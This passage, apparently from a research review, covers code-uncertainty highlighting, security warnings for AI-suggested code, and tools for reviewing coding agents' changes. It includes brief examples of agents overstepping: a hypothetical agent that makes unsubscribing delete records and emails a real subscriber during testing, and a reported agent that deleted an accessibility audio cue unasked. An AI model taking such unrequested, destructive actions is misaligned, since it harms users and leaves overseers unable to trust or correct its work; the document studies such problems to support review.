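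| Most Common Word: find the most frequent word that isn't banned | `List` used without importing it, `fromkeys` used wrongly | A comment, some correct code and `fromkeys` | Only `List` and `fromkeys` |

Participants in all three conditions could run their code and a set of unit tests whenever they liked, so the control condition included ordinary tools. The results were:

| Average | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model | p |
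| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | .002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | .145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | .009 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | .228 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < .001 |

The p-values in the table are for tests of any difference among the conditions. Pairwise comparisons support the edit model less strongly. Participants were significantly faster with its highlights than with generation-probability highlights (p = .003), but the 40-second gain over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = .066). The evidence for basing highlights on edit likelihood rather than generation probability is therefore stronger than the evidence for highlighting at all. Participants also added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than with no highlights (p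 = .010). This suggests less work, though on its own it could also mean that they left errors in place.

The time limit makes these numbers harder to interpret. Seventy percent of participants ran out of time both without highlights and with generation-probability highlights, compared with 44% with the edit model. Judging from the averages, those who finished took about 7.6 minutes without highlights and 7.5 with the edit model, so nearly all of the 40-second reduction comes from more people finishing. The true reduction may well be larger, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect, because the limit cut off the slowest attempts.

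The tests-passed figures mostly reflect whether participants finished in time. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed every test, whatever highlights they saw. On all three tasks, the average was highest with the edit model's highlights and lowest with those based on generation probability, which is suggestive but not independent of the result for time.

All the code was faulty, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, and here participants learned this from the unit tests. This experiment therefore measured how quickly people could find and repair a known fault, not whether highlights help them decide to accept or reject a suggestion.

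### Which tokens people changed

The clearest sign that the edit model changed behaviour comes from individual tokens:

| Tokens | Edited without highlights | Edited with the highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those the edit model marks | 46.5% | 64.7% |
| Those with low generation probabilities | 23.2% | 26.1% |

Programmers were already likely to edit the tokens that the edit model marked, and shading those tokens made them even more likely to do so. Shading the low-probability tokens had little effect on whether they edited them, so yellow shading alone evidently doesn't prompt edits. One participant called the generation-probability highlights noise and ignored them completely.

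The edit-model highlights don't appear to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code. People changed more of the marked code than they did without highlights, and about as much of the unmarked code. The researchers report that unmarked tokens survived unedited 87.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for all tokens in the condition without highlights (p < .001), but the second figure includes the faulty tokens, so the two aren't comparable. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the same unmarked tokens also survived about 87% of the time without highlights.

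### What programmers wanted from highlights

Even the edit model's highlights scored only 3.92 out of 7 for usefulness, which is roughly neutral. Several participants said that the shading showed them where to look but not what was wrong, or whether to add or delete something. When participants ranked the three tools, 13 put the edit model first, 9 preferred no highlights and 8 chose generation probability. These rankings are weak evidence about the highlights because each tool came with a different task. One participant put the edit model "dead last" and the generation-probability tool first because the latter "gave me Python code that worked".

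The researchers then showed participants pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole suggestion, since a suggestion that is 90% likely to be right still needs debugging and a single score doesn't show where to look. Almost all rejected exact percentages on each token. Several liked darker and lighter shading, which would help them decide what to check first in long code. They didn't want highlights that kept updating as they typed, and some asked for a slider to control how much the tool highlighted.

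Participants also saw little use in a menu of alternative tokens. "It's faster for me to go there and insert the colon," one said. They thought alternatives for a whole line or block would be more useful, and many wanted an explanation of why the tool was uncertain.

### Six programmers' edits

The edit model's highlights were good because they were based on how other programmers had already corrected the same suggestions. Before the experiment, the researchers gave the suggestions to nine other programmers, six for each task, and recorded which tokens they changed to make the code work. A token's edit likelihood was the share of the six who had edited it, and the tool highlighted tokens that at least four had edited. It never had to predict anything about new code. On the Most Common Word task, correcting the two highlighted items was the smallest change that fixed the program.

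Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately tested what they call a best case, to find out whether highlights could help at all before anyone trained a general edit model. Their results therefore show roughly what near-ideal highlights could do under a short time limit. A tool that has to guess what to highlight would presumably do worse. For a best case, it's a little disappointing that half of the tests still failed on average.

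An edit model learns from the errors people correct, so even with more data it can't learn about errors that nobody notices. It may also learn matters of taste, such as one programmer's habit of renaming variables.

Base 7 illustrates the first problem. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass all the unit tests, but it still failed on an edge case they didn't cover. The correct fix was to add code, and a highlight can only mark code that already exists. Three of the nine people with edit-model highlights made this mistake, compared with three of ten with generation-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

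Those who made the mistake with the edit model submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with generation-probability highlights. They may have fixed what the tool marked and stopped looking. But these averages come from only three, two and three people respectively, and the researchers treat them as inconclusive. The interviews add support for this concern, since several participants took a lack of highlighting as a sign that code was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one said. If programmers generally read highlights this way, incomplete highlighting could increase overreliance on unhighlighted code.

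Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents edit highlights as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users. The warning is better supported than the recommendation, because the experiment did not show that overreliance fell.

### Predicting edits in new code

A working tool must estimate how likely code is to be edited before anyone has repaired it. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested several ways to do this. They had GPT-4o write code for 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, they asked stronger models to repair it with as few changes as possible. They treated the repaired lines as the ones a good highlight should mark.

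They wanted estimates to be calibrated, meaning that among all lines with an estimated 30% chance of needing a change, about 30% really do. Calibration alone isn't enough. If one line in five needs changing, a method that says "20%" for every line is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing what to highlight. The researchers therefore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and what happened (1 for a change, 0 for none), and compared it with the score of that lazy method:

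skill = (lazy method's Brier score − method's Brier score) / lazy method's Brier score

In this example, the lazy method scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A method that scores 0.13 has a skill of about 0.19, so its error is roughly a fifth lower than the lazy method's.

They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct line more confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The results for lines written by GPT-4o, after a standard rescaling of the estimates, were:

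| Method | AUC, all problems | Skill, all problems | Skill, code from GitHub projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest generation probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five more versions of the code | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model how confident it is in each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe using a small model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe using a larger model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

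A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations as the model processes code. It is trained on repaired examples to recognize which patterns accompany faults. Probes performed best overall, but they did badly on functions from real GitHub projects when they had been trained only on other kinds of problem. In that case, comparing several versions of the code worked better. Generation probability was a poor indicator of faults in every setting.

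It's possible to translate these figures into highlights, if confidence follows bell curves of equal width for correct and faulty lines. An AUC of 0.78 then corresponds to a d' of about 1.1, and 0.61 to about 0.4. Suppose that 20 of 100 lines are faulty and the tool shades enough lines to catch 14 of them:

| Method | Faulty lines shaded (of 20) | Correct lines shaded (of 80) | Share of shaded lines that are faulty |
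| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best probe | 14 | 23 | 38% |
| Generation probability | 14 | 44 | 24% |

Highlighting based on generation probability would shade more than half of the code yellow, and a shaded line would be only slightly more likely to be faulty than any other. The probe is much better but still far less precise than the edit model in the experiment, which marked a single character in Base 7. Gros and Devanbu didn't test their highlights on programmers, so it is not known whether highlights of this quality help.

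Another study of whole programs found less promising results for models' own uncertainty. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried 17 measures of uncertainty on programs from four open models. The best measure for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no measure was best for every combination.

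*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that a few decisive tokens carry most of the uncertainty in code, and that averaging over the whole program hides them. But when Rathnasuriya and Yang looked only at the least confident tenth of each program's tokens, wrong programs still looked much like right ones. On a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries, CodeLlama gave these tokens an average probability of 0.730 in its wrong programs and 0.602 in its right ones, the reverse of what a highlighting tool needs. Overall, 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs were correct, but none of the 10% with the highest average confidence were.

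Rescaling the estimates didn't help much. On a set of basic Python problems, it reduced the Brier score for CodeLlama's average confidence from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score was only 0.001. The rescaled estimates reflected how often the model fails overall, but they did little to distinguish the programs that fail from those that work.

All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026. Somewhat encouragingly, the models' internal numbers differed between right and wrong programs even where the output probabilities didn't. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, likewise found a strong internal signal of whether a whole answer is correct, but locating the faulty line, which highlighting requires, was substantially harder.

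### Leaving a blank instead

A general edit model would need data on how programmers edit suggestions, which companies that run completion tools already record. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such records from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. In 3 million interactions, 61% of suggestions were either edited after acceptance or rejected despite being more than 80% similar to the code the programmer then wrote, which suggests that many were wrong in only a few places.

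Instead of highlighting those places, the researchers trained models to leave blanks there for the programmer to fill. Their argument compares two costs. If the model guesses, the programmer pays to find and correct the guess when it's wrong. If the model leaves a blank, the programmer always pays to fill it. A blank is cheaper when

probability of the best guess < 1 − (cost of filling a blank / cost of correcting an error)

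If filling a blank takes 3 seconds and correcting a wrong guess takes 10, the model should leave a blank whenever its best guess is less than 70% likely to be right. In tests on recorded edits, the trained models reduced the estimated effort of editing by 19% to 50%. These reductions were calculated rather than measured with people at work.

A programmer can overlook a highlight but not a blank. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are realistic, though, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models often get details wrong with high certainty. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong constant will write it in instead of leaving a blank. They hope that training on real edits teaches the model where it tends to be wrong, but errors that programmers never noticed are missing from these records too.

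### HiLDe: highlights with alternatives

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that highlights places where the model had alternatives, rather than probable errors. If a user asks for code that stores a password, for example, the model might write a line that scrambles it with the function SHA-256. HiLDe shades the function's name. When the user clicks on it, the editor lists other functions the model could have used, each with a short explanation. One of them, scrypt, makes guessing passwords by brute force much slower. If the user picks scrypt, HiLDe rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

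The researchers first tried ordinary entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy has the same weakness as generation probability. If four variable names are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the model gives SHA-256 a probability of 95% and scrypt 5%, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, although the second choice matters far more. HiLDe corrects for this in four steps:

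1. The model that writes the code also reports the likeliest alternatives to each token.
2. It continues each alternative to the end of the line, to show what the code would look like.
3. A second, smaller model compares each version with the original. It labels the difference as significant, minor or incorrect, explains it and scores its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HiLDe adjusts the probabilities of the alternatives according to the importance score and recalculates the entropy, so that it highlights only a handful of important choices.

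The experiment had 18 participants: 16 students and two professional engineers. Each did two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with a control assistant, and had 15 minutes for each task. The control assistant used the same model and offered up to five complete suggestions to choose from, but no highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code. They told participants to submit code they would be comfortable publishing, but didn't tell them to focus on security.

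| Average | HiLDe | Control | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities left in the code | 2.67 | 3.89 | .01 |
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 76 | 36 | < .001 |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 396 | .053 |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 2.0 | 1.9 | .4 |
| Confidence in the solution (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | .8 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with the other assistant. This seems to come from their own decisions rather than luckier suggestions, because the recordings show participants deliberately making code more secure 42 times, 71% of them with HiLDe. Across both assistants, the code passed the basic tests in 70 of 72 tasks.

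Tasks took about two minutes (30%) longer with HiLDe than with the plain assistant, a difference just short of significance. None of the measures of cognitive load differed significantly, though three participants found the highlights and alternatives overwhelming at times. Several participants said they would use HiLDe for unfamiliar work and the plain assistant when they wanted quick answers.

Confidence was again unrelated to quality. Participants wrote better code with HiLDe but were about as confident without it. Anaya González and colleagues argue that HiLDe therefore gave people a more accurate sense of their solutions, but confidence that stays the same whether the code is better or worse doesn't reflect its quality. They also say that participants trusted AI code more with HiLDe, but the averages they report show the opposite (3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 with the control).

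One reason the control group's five suggestions helped so little is that, in the password task, the control assistant only ever suggested SHA-256, without the random extra text that makes stored passwords harder to crack. Every control solution was insecure in this respect. Five participants took the repetition as a sign of quality, and one concluded that this was "the only true way to do this". This is a problem for the method that did best on GitHub code in the calibration study, which treats agreement among several versions as evidence that the code is right, because if a bad habit is common in the training data, all the versions will contain it.

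HiLDe's highlights came with alternatives and explanations, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Ordinary highlights achieved little, so the alternatives probably account for much of the benefit. They showed secure code to people who hadn't thought to ask for it. One participant with HiLDe noticed the highlight on `scanf`, a function for reading user input in the C language, read that `fgets` limits the number of characters, and switched to it. A participant with the control assistant half-remembered that `scanf` was unsafe, looked through suggestions that included safer options, and accepted an insecure one.

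The researchers had also tuned HiLDe's instructions slightly towards security, the outcome they measured. Some of its explanations explicitly described an option as more secure, much like warnings that name a security flaw. HiLDe might help less with faults its designers hadn't anticipated. Because the tasks made insecure code likely, the study provides little evidence of how highlights affect code that was already good.

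HiLDe can offer only alternatives that the model generates. One task required code that opened files only in a permitted folder. Participants using HiLDe often chose an alternative that blocked the obvious way out of the folder, but none guarded against a symbolic link, a file inside the folder that redirects to a location outside it. One participant fixed the whole problem using the control assistant and the library's documentation.

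## Warning about insecure suggestions

Warning programmers that a suggestion is insecure is a more direct way to reduce vulnerabilities than HiLDe's highlighted alternatives. Programmers need this kind of help because they usually check code by running and testing it, which tends to miss security faults.

### Three ways to store a password

Suppose a programmer asks for code that saves a new user's password. An assistant could write any of these:

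```python
# Plain text
stored = password

# Fast hash
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# Slow hash with a random salt
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
```

With a matching login function, all three versions accept the right password and reject a wrong one, so they pass the same functional tests, and their differences matter only if someone steals the database.

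A thief who steals the plain-text version can read every password. A hash function turns a password into a string that nobody can directly turn back, so the thief has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. MD5 is fast, which helps the thief, while bcrypt is slow on purpose. Suppose the thief can try 10 billion guesses a second against MD5 but only 10,000 against bcrypt. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lowercase letters, and trying them all would take:

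- MD5: 209 billion / 10 billion per second = about 21 seconds
- bcrypt: 209 billion / 10,000 per second = about 242 days

A salt is random text that the program adds to each password before hashing it and stores beside the result. It prevents the thief from comparing each guess with every account at once, so the 242 days apply to each account separately.

Like code that saves passwords, code that opens encrypted connections can have security faults that tests miss, as *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains. A program should check a server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. Code that accepts any certificate still connects to the right server in every test, but it will also connect to an attacker who impersonates that server, so passing the tests is no evidence that the code is secure.

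### Who checks for security

Programmers rarely add a missing security requirement themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports on professional engineers who worked on security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None of them put a security requirement in their first prompt, although some had just explained the relevant vulnerability in an interview. This habit predates AI assistants. When Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired freelance developers for a password task, the freelancers didn't store passwords securely unless asked to.

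Next-edit suggestions make it even easier to skip the check. These tools use the code a programmer has recently viewed and edited to propose the next change, possibly in another file, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who briefly opened a file containing a secret key. The tool later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the project.

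Lyu and colleagues also surveyed developers at a large IT company and students at a US university, and kept 269 responses. Of the respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure next-edit suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked security. Most (57.2%) focused on whether the logic worked, and 14.9% relied on tests alone. In addition, 55.0% said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean.

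The 12.3% is low for a group in which about a third specialised in cybersecurity, but it may be an underestimate. The question seems to have allowed only one answer, so some people who chose logic may also check security. Lyu and colleagues conclude that only developers with both security knowledge and long experience reliably detect these risks. A survey can't establish that, because people who reported seeing no leaked data may have overlooked it or never encountered any.

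### An assistant that recommended MD5

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether interventions could make up for this lack of attention. The researchers gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task in one of four conditions. Three conditions included a ChatGPT lookalike manipulated to suggest MD5.

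The researchers studied three kinds of help: security prompts, warnings that an AI suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage. The guidelines came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, and NIST, the US standards agency. In principle, a prompt adds the unstated requirement, a warning identifies a fault in one suggestion, and a guideline describes what to use instead.

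*From Preventive to Reactive* found that prompts, guidelines and notifications about insecure recommendations all improved participants' awareness of security. The prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the people who received notifications still accepted weak code. They wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

A more prominent warning would help people who missed the notification, but probably not those who read it and still thought the code was secure. The second group needed a reason to change their minds, such as a demonstration of how quickly someone can guess an MD5-protected password.

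The 32% doesn't measure how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the same code without it. The other 68% did not necessarily submit secure code. Someone who replaced MD5 with unsalted SHA-256, for example, would have rejected the suggestion but would still be using a fast hash. The groups were also small, averaging 19 people (76 across four conditions), and a percentage from one group of that size is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

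As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants lost nothing by distrusting the AI, so the results can't show whether warnings help people tell insecure suggestions from secure ones or only make people more suspicious.

### What an explicit instruction changed

An overlapping team measured the effect of a simple instruction in more detail. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelance developers to complete a website's registration code in Java. They randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group received the extra sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Another was told to use an AI tool of their choice, a third received both instructions, and the fourth received neither. All four groups were free to use AI.

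The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7. Plain text scores 0, MD5 without a salt scores 1 and SHA-256 without a salt scores 2. Bcrypt with a random salt usually scores 6, which they treat as the industry standard. A score of 7 requires a function such as Argon2, which also uses a lot of memory to slow down guessing.

| Extra instructions | Plain text at first | Industry standard at first | Average first score | Average final score |
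| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(The counts come from the published results for each participant and leave out two people whose code didn't work. "Plain text" includes Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Final scores include the changes people made after the researchers asked those with plain-text passwords to fix them.)

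Initially, 32 of the 38 people who did not receive the security instruction stored passwords in plain text, compared with 9 of the 40 who did receive it. Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. The instruction to use AI made no significant difference.

People also overestimated what they would have done unprompted. Of the 40 who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely anyway. In the other two groups, only 6 of 38 initially used any kind of hash.

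The security instruction doesn't seem to have added much time. The median time was 4.1 hours with that instruction alone and 4.6 hours with no extra instructions. These figures are rough because some recorded times exceed a day and the times may include the later repairs.

Yardim and colleagues report that in the group instructed both to use AI and to attend to security, people who used AI scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = .014). First scores averaged 4.6 with AI and 0.9 without. But the seven non-users had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them had also stored the password in plain text, so they may have scored lower because they paid less attention to instructions. In the group that received only the security instruction, participants were free to choose whether to use AI, and the averages were much closer, at 4.2 with AI and 3.7 without.

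AI offered little protection when nobody mentioned security. In the group told only to use AI, 14 people used it and produced working code, but 12 of them initially stored passwords in plain text. These results date from the first half of 2024, and a newer assistant might well suggest bcrypt without being asked.

### From a warning to secure code

The researchers' request to fix plain-text passwords resembled a warning that is never wrong, because they sent it only after finding readable passwords in the database. The results show how many people acted on it and how many succeeded:

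| Result of the request | Participants (of 41) |
| --- | --- |
| Didn't submit a new version | 6 |
| Submitted a new version with readable passwords | 2 |
| Hashed the passwords, but below the industry standard | 14 |
| Reached the industry standard | 19 |

Thirty-five of the 41 responded, but fewer than half of the 41 ended up with code that met the standard. Counting only responses would have made the request look much more successful than it was.

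All six people who submitted nothing new had used Base64 and thought the passwords were already protected. Three were confident that they had "encrypted" them. Asking these people to store passwords securely therefore didn't help. A warning that named Base64 and showed the decoded password might have worked better.

Yardim and colleagues also observed 21 computer science students doing a similar task in a laboratory, and the screen recordings show other reasons why good advice went unused. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and used all of its suggestions except bcrypt, later saying they hadn't been aware of security. Another tried to use bcrypt as recommended but couldn't add the library to the project. When the student asked for a way to hash a password without adding libraries, ChatGPT supplied SHA-256 without a salt.

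That second student knew there was a problem and had the right solution in front of them. An assistant could help here by explaining how to install the library, or by warning that the replacement is weaker. Yardim and colleagues recommend warnings for this kind of fallback request, but they didn't test them.

General scepticism towards AI wasn't much protection either. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust its security suggestions, yet only two students checked each piece of code before using it.

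### False confidence

The best-known early warning about false confidence comes from Perry and colleagues, who gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three programming languages. According to Yardim and colleagues' summary, participants with an assistant based on an OpenAI Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to think their code was secure. Participants who distrusted the assistant and wrote precise prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

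Other early experiments had less alarming results. Sandoval and colleagues found that AI access raised the rate of security bugs among 58 students by no more than 10%. In a study of 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot users wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems, but they saw no effect on the easier one.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 159 developers built a small web application where users log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security. They looked for five common types of vulnerability and found no significant difference between the groups, but people with more programming experience wrote more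 secure code.

The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for breaking their group's rules on AI use. If the rule-breakers differed from the rest, for example by being weaker programmers who wanted AI help, this could have distorted the comparison.

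Mousavi and colleagues asked 44 professional Java developers to set up an encrypted connection in one task and get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox in another. Each developer used Copilot, running GPT-4o, for one task and no AI for the other. Copilot made working code more likely, especially on the harder Gmail task, and slightly reduced some insecure patterns. But it didn't significantly improve security overall or enable participants to produce fully secure implementations.

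All 44 participants knew that the researchers would judge security, but only two explicitly considered it in their prompts. Many also failed to recognise that their finished code was insecure. These results seem to conflict with the large effect of the one-sentence instruction in Yardim and colleagues' experiment, but differences between the tasks may explain this. The sentence about passwords identified a single problem with a well-known solution. Setting up an encrypted connection requires several decisions, including which version of the protocol to allow and how to check the server's certificate and name, and telling developers that security matters doesn't identify any of them.

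More specific prompts would probably help up to a point. After the experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tried prompts aimed at particular security problems. These corrected some of the faults, but Copilot still didn't reliably avoid all of them.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

The warnings in these password experiments concerned insecure code, but real tools also flag secure code. Scanners search code for known insecure patterns. A scanner that flags every use of MD5 will catch the password example above, but it will also flag a script that uses MD5 to find duplicate photos, where a fast hash does no harm. Distinguishing the two uses requires information about what the code is for.

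How often a warning is right also depends on prevalence. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of insecure suggestions and 10% of secure ones. For every 1,000 suggestions, it would produce:

| Share of suggestions that are insecure | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

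The first row resembles the experiment with the manipulated assistant. The second is close to an early analysis by Pearce and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues cite. Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs that Copilot wrote for situations chosen because common weaknesses were likely. Everyday code probably belongs further down the table, since much of it has little to do with security. A programmer who took each warning seriously in an experiment might reasonably learn to dismiss the same scanner's warnings at work.

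Dismissing all the warnings would be a mistake if a missed fault could have serious consequences. In the last row, a programmer who spends five minutes on each of the 116 warnings finds one real fault every 32 minutes on average. That is worth the time for a payroll system but not for the photo script. The estimate holds only if the programmer recognises a real fault when the scanner flags it, which many of the participants above did not.

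People also ignore scanners for reasons other than false alarms. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites research by Johnson and colleagues in which developers misinterpreted warnings, couldn't tell how serious they were, or found the tools hard to fit into their work. A warning that names the attack and offers working replacement code would address the first two problems. Jost and colleagues ran two scanners on their participants' finished code, but only to check their own review, so their experiment didn't test whether the warnings would have helped the developers.

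Building security advice into a library puts it where the library's users will see it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) studied this approach for cryptographic libraries, which require developers to make many choices whose security consequences are hard to judge. A library can respond to an insecure call whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can warn only about its own use. A program that stores passwords in plain text would not trigger a warning because it never calls a cryptographic library.

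An explicit instruction can cover that case, but someone has to remember to give it. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, recommends writing security requirements into the file of standing instructions that many coding assistants read. The assistant then receives them with every request, even when the programmer is thinking only about whether the code works. OpenSSF advises keeping these instructions short and specific, which is consistent with the difference between the password and encrypted-connection experiments.

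Standing instructions could also make scanner warnings less reliable. If the instructions cut the share of insecure suggestions from 10% to 2%, the code would be much safer. But in the calculation above, the share of warnings that are correct would fall from 50% to 16%, giving programmers more reason to ignore the remaining warnings.

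## Aids for reviewing changes made by coding agents

Standing instructions can steer a coding agent towards secure code, but a programmer still has to decide whether to keep each change, which may cover many files. Suppose the programmer with the mailing list asks an agent to add a page where people can unsubscribe. The agent edits nine files, and the new page works. But the agent has copied the code that converts addresses to lowercase into a second file instead of reusing it, so a later fix to one copy won't fix the other. It has also made unsubscribing delete a person's record. If the programmer later imports an old spreadsheet of addresses, anyone in it who had unsubscribed will start getting emails again.

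The duplicated code is a structural fault, and deleting records is a design decision that the programmer never made. Neither looks wrong on any single line, and live values for a single function wouldn't reveal either problem. While testing its work, the agent may also have sent a real email to a subscriber, which would appear in the list of commands it ran but not in the diff.

Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, add that a reviewer can't ask the model what it meant, as they could a colleague, and that the model presents risky and routine code with the same confidence. In a workshop they ran, 17 practitioners listed the problems of reviewing such changes and voted on how serious they were. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The researchers then designed a review tool that marks risky files and lines. Of 43 practitioners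 who were shown an animation of it, 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort, but nobody reviewed any code with it, so the study didn't test whether it does.

### Four aids and what their studies measured

People have used four other aids on working software. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps how a change alters a project's structure. VibeTrace (Yan, Lei and colleagues, *From Watching to Steering*, 2026) draws the steps an agent took. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of the project beside the chat. Aporia (Kasibatla and colleagues), which asks design questions before the agent starts coding, keeps the answers in a list.

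| Aid | Compared with | Participants | What the study measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rasoi | Nothing | 12 | Users' experiences and self-reported understanding |
| VibeTrace | The agent's ordinary log | 20 | Understanding of the agent's steps and location of errors in them |
| Vibe-GUIDE | The same agent with chat only | 16 | Task completion, time and understanding of the code |
| Aporia | Claude Code | 14 | Whether people could correctly describe what their code did |

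None of the four studies measured whether programmers were right to accept or reject changes, and this can't be inferred from the outcomes they did measure. A programmer may understand that unsubscribing deletes the record, but will still accept the code if they don't think of the old spreadsheet. Another might see a test fail and rightly reject the change without understanding it. In the PISTA experiment on spreadsheets, participants explained the agent's work more fully, but their spreadsheets were hardly more correct. Task completion is an even worse measure of judgement, because a capable agent can finish a task while the programmer checks nothing.

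### Rasoi: a map of structural changes

Rasoi shows a diff of a project's parts and the connections between them. After each edit, the coding agent writes a structured description of the project, and Rasoi compares it with the previous one. It then draws a map that marks what the agent added, modified or removed. The map's levels come from C4, an existing method for drawing software architecture. The user starts with the whole system and the outside services it depends on, and can zoom in on its main parts and then their components.

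Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The summary in Rasoi's map showed one removed element, and the developer discovered that the agent had deleted an audio cue that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a web app into modules. The map showed no new parts, so the developer became suspicious before running anything, and the code turned out to be broken.

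An ordinary diff would also have listed the deleted audio code, though perhaps among hundreds of other lines. The developers might have noticed the deletion there, or when they next used the app. The study had no control condition, so nobody can tell how many of these problems developers would have missed with ordinary tools, as Sahni and colleagues acknowledge. They chose real projects over a shared task to see how developers use such maps in their own work. They did not measure accuracy, time or cognitive load.

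In the closing survey, 10 of the 12 developers agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, and only 2 agreed that it made them trust the agent more. This makes sense for a tool meant to support checking. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments on assertions and on silent faults, and it may be no better here.

The map also depends on the agent under review. If the agent is wrong about how two parts of the project interact, the map may repeat the error, much as models copied a program's mistakes into the conditions they wrote for it. The study didn't measure how often the maps were wrong. A program that extracted the connections from the code would depend less on the agent, but it couldn't describe the purpose of each part as easily.

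### VibeTrace: the agent's steps as a diagram

Coding agents log what they do, and a log can run to hundreds of entries. VibeTrace turns this log into a diagram in which each action, such as reading a file or running a command, is a node with an icon. Larger nodes took longer, and failed actions are red. Clicking on a node opens the matching part of the log. The user can also return to an earlier step and give a new instruction there. The agent then continues on a new branch, keeping the work done up to that point. One user disliked the style of a meal-suggestion site his agent had built, so he branched off just before the coding began and told the agent to ask about the design first.

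Yan and colleagues tested the diagram with ten excerpts from real coding sessions, writing a multiple-choice question for each about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered five questions using VibeTrace's diagrams and five using the native log of OpenCode, the agent on which VibeTrace is built. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped the formats, so every excerpt appeared both as a diagram and as a log.

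| Average | VibeTrace | Native log | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 95.0% | 76.0% | < .01 |
| Seconds per question | 44.0 | 99.7 | < .001 |

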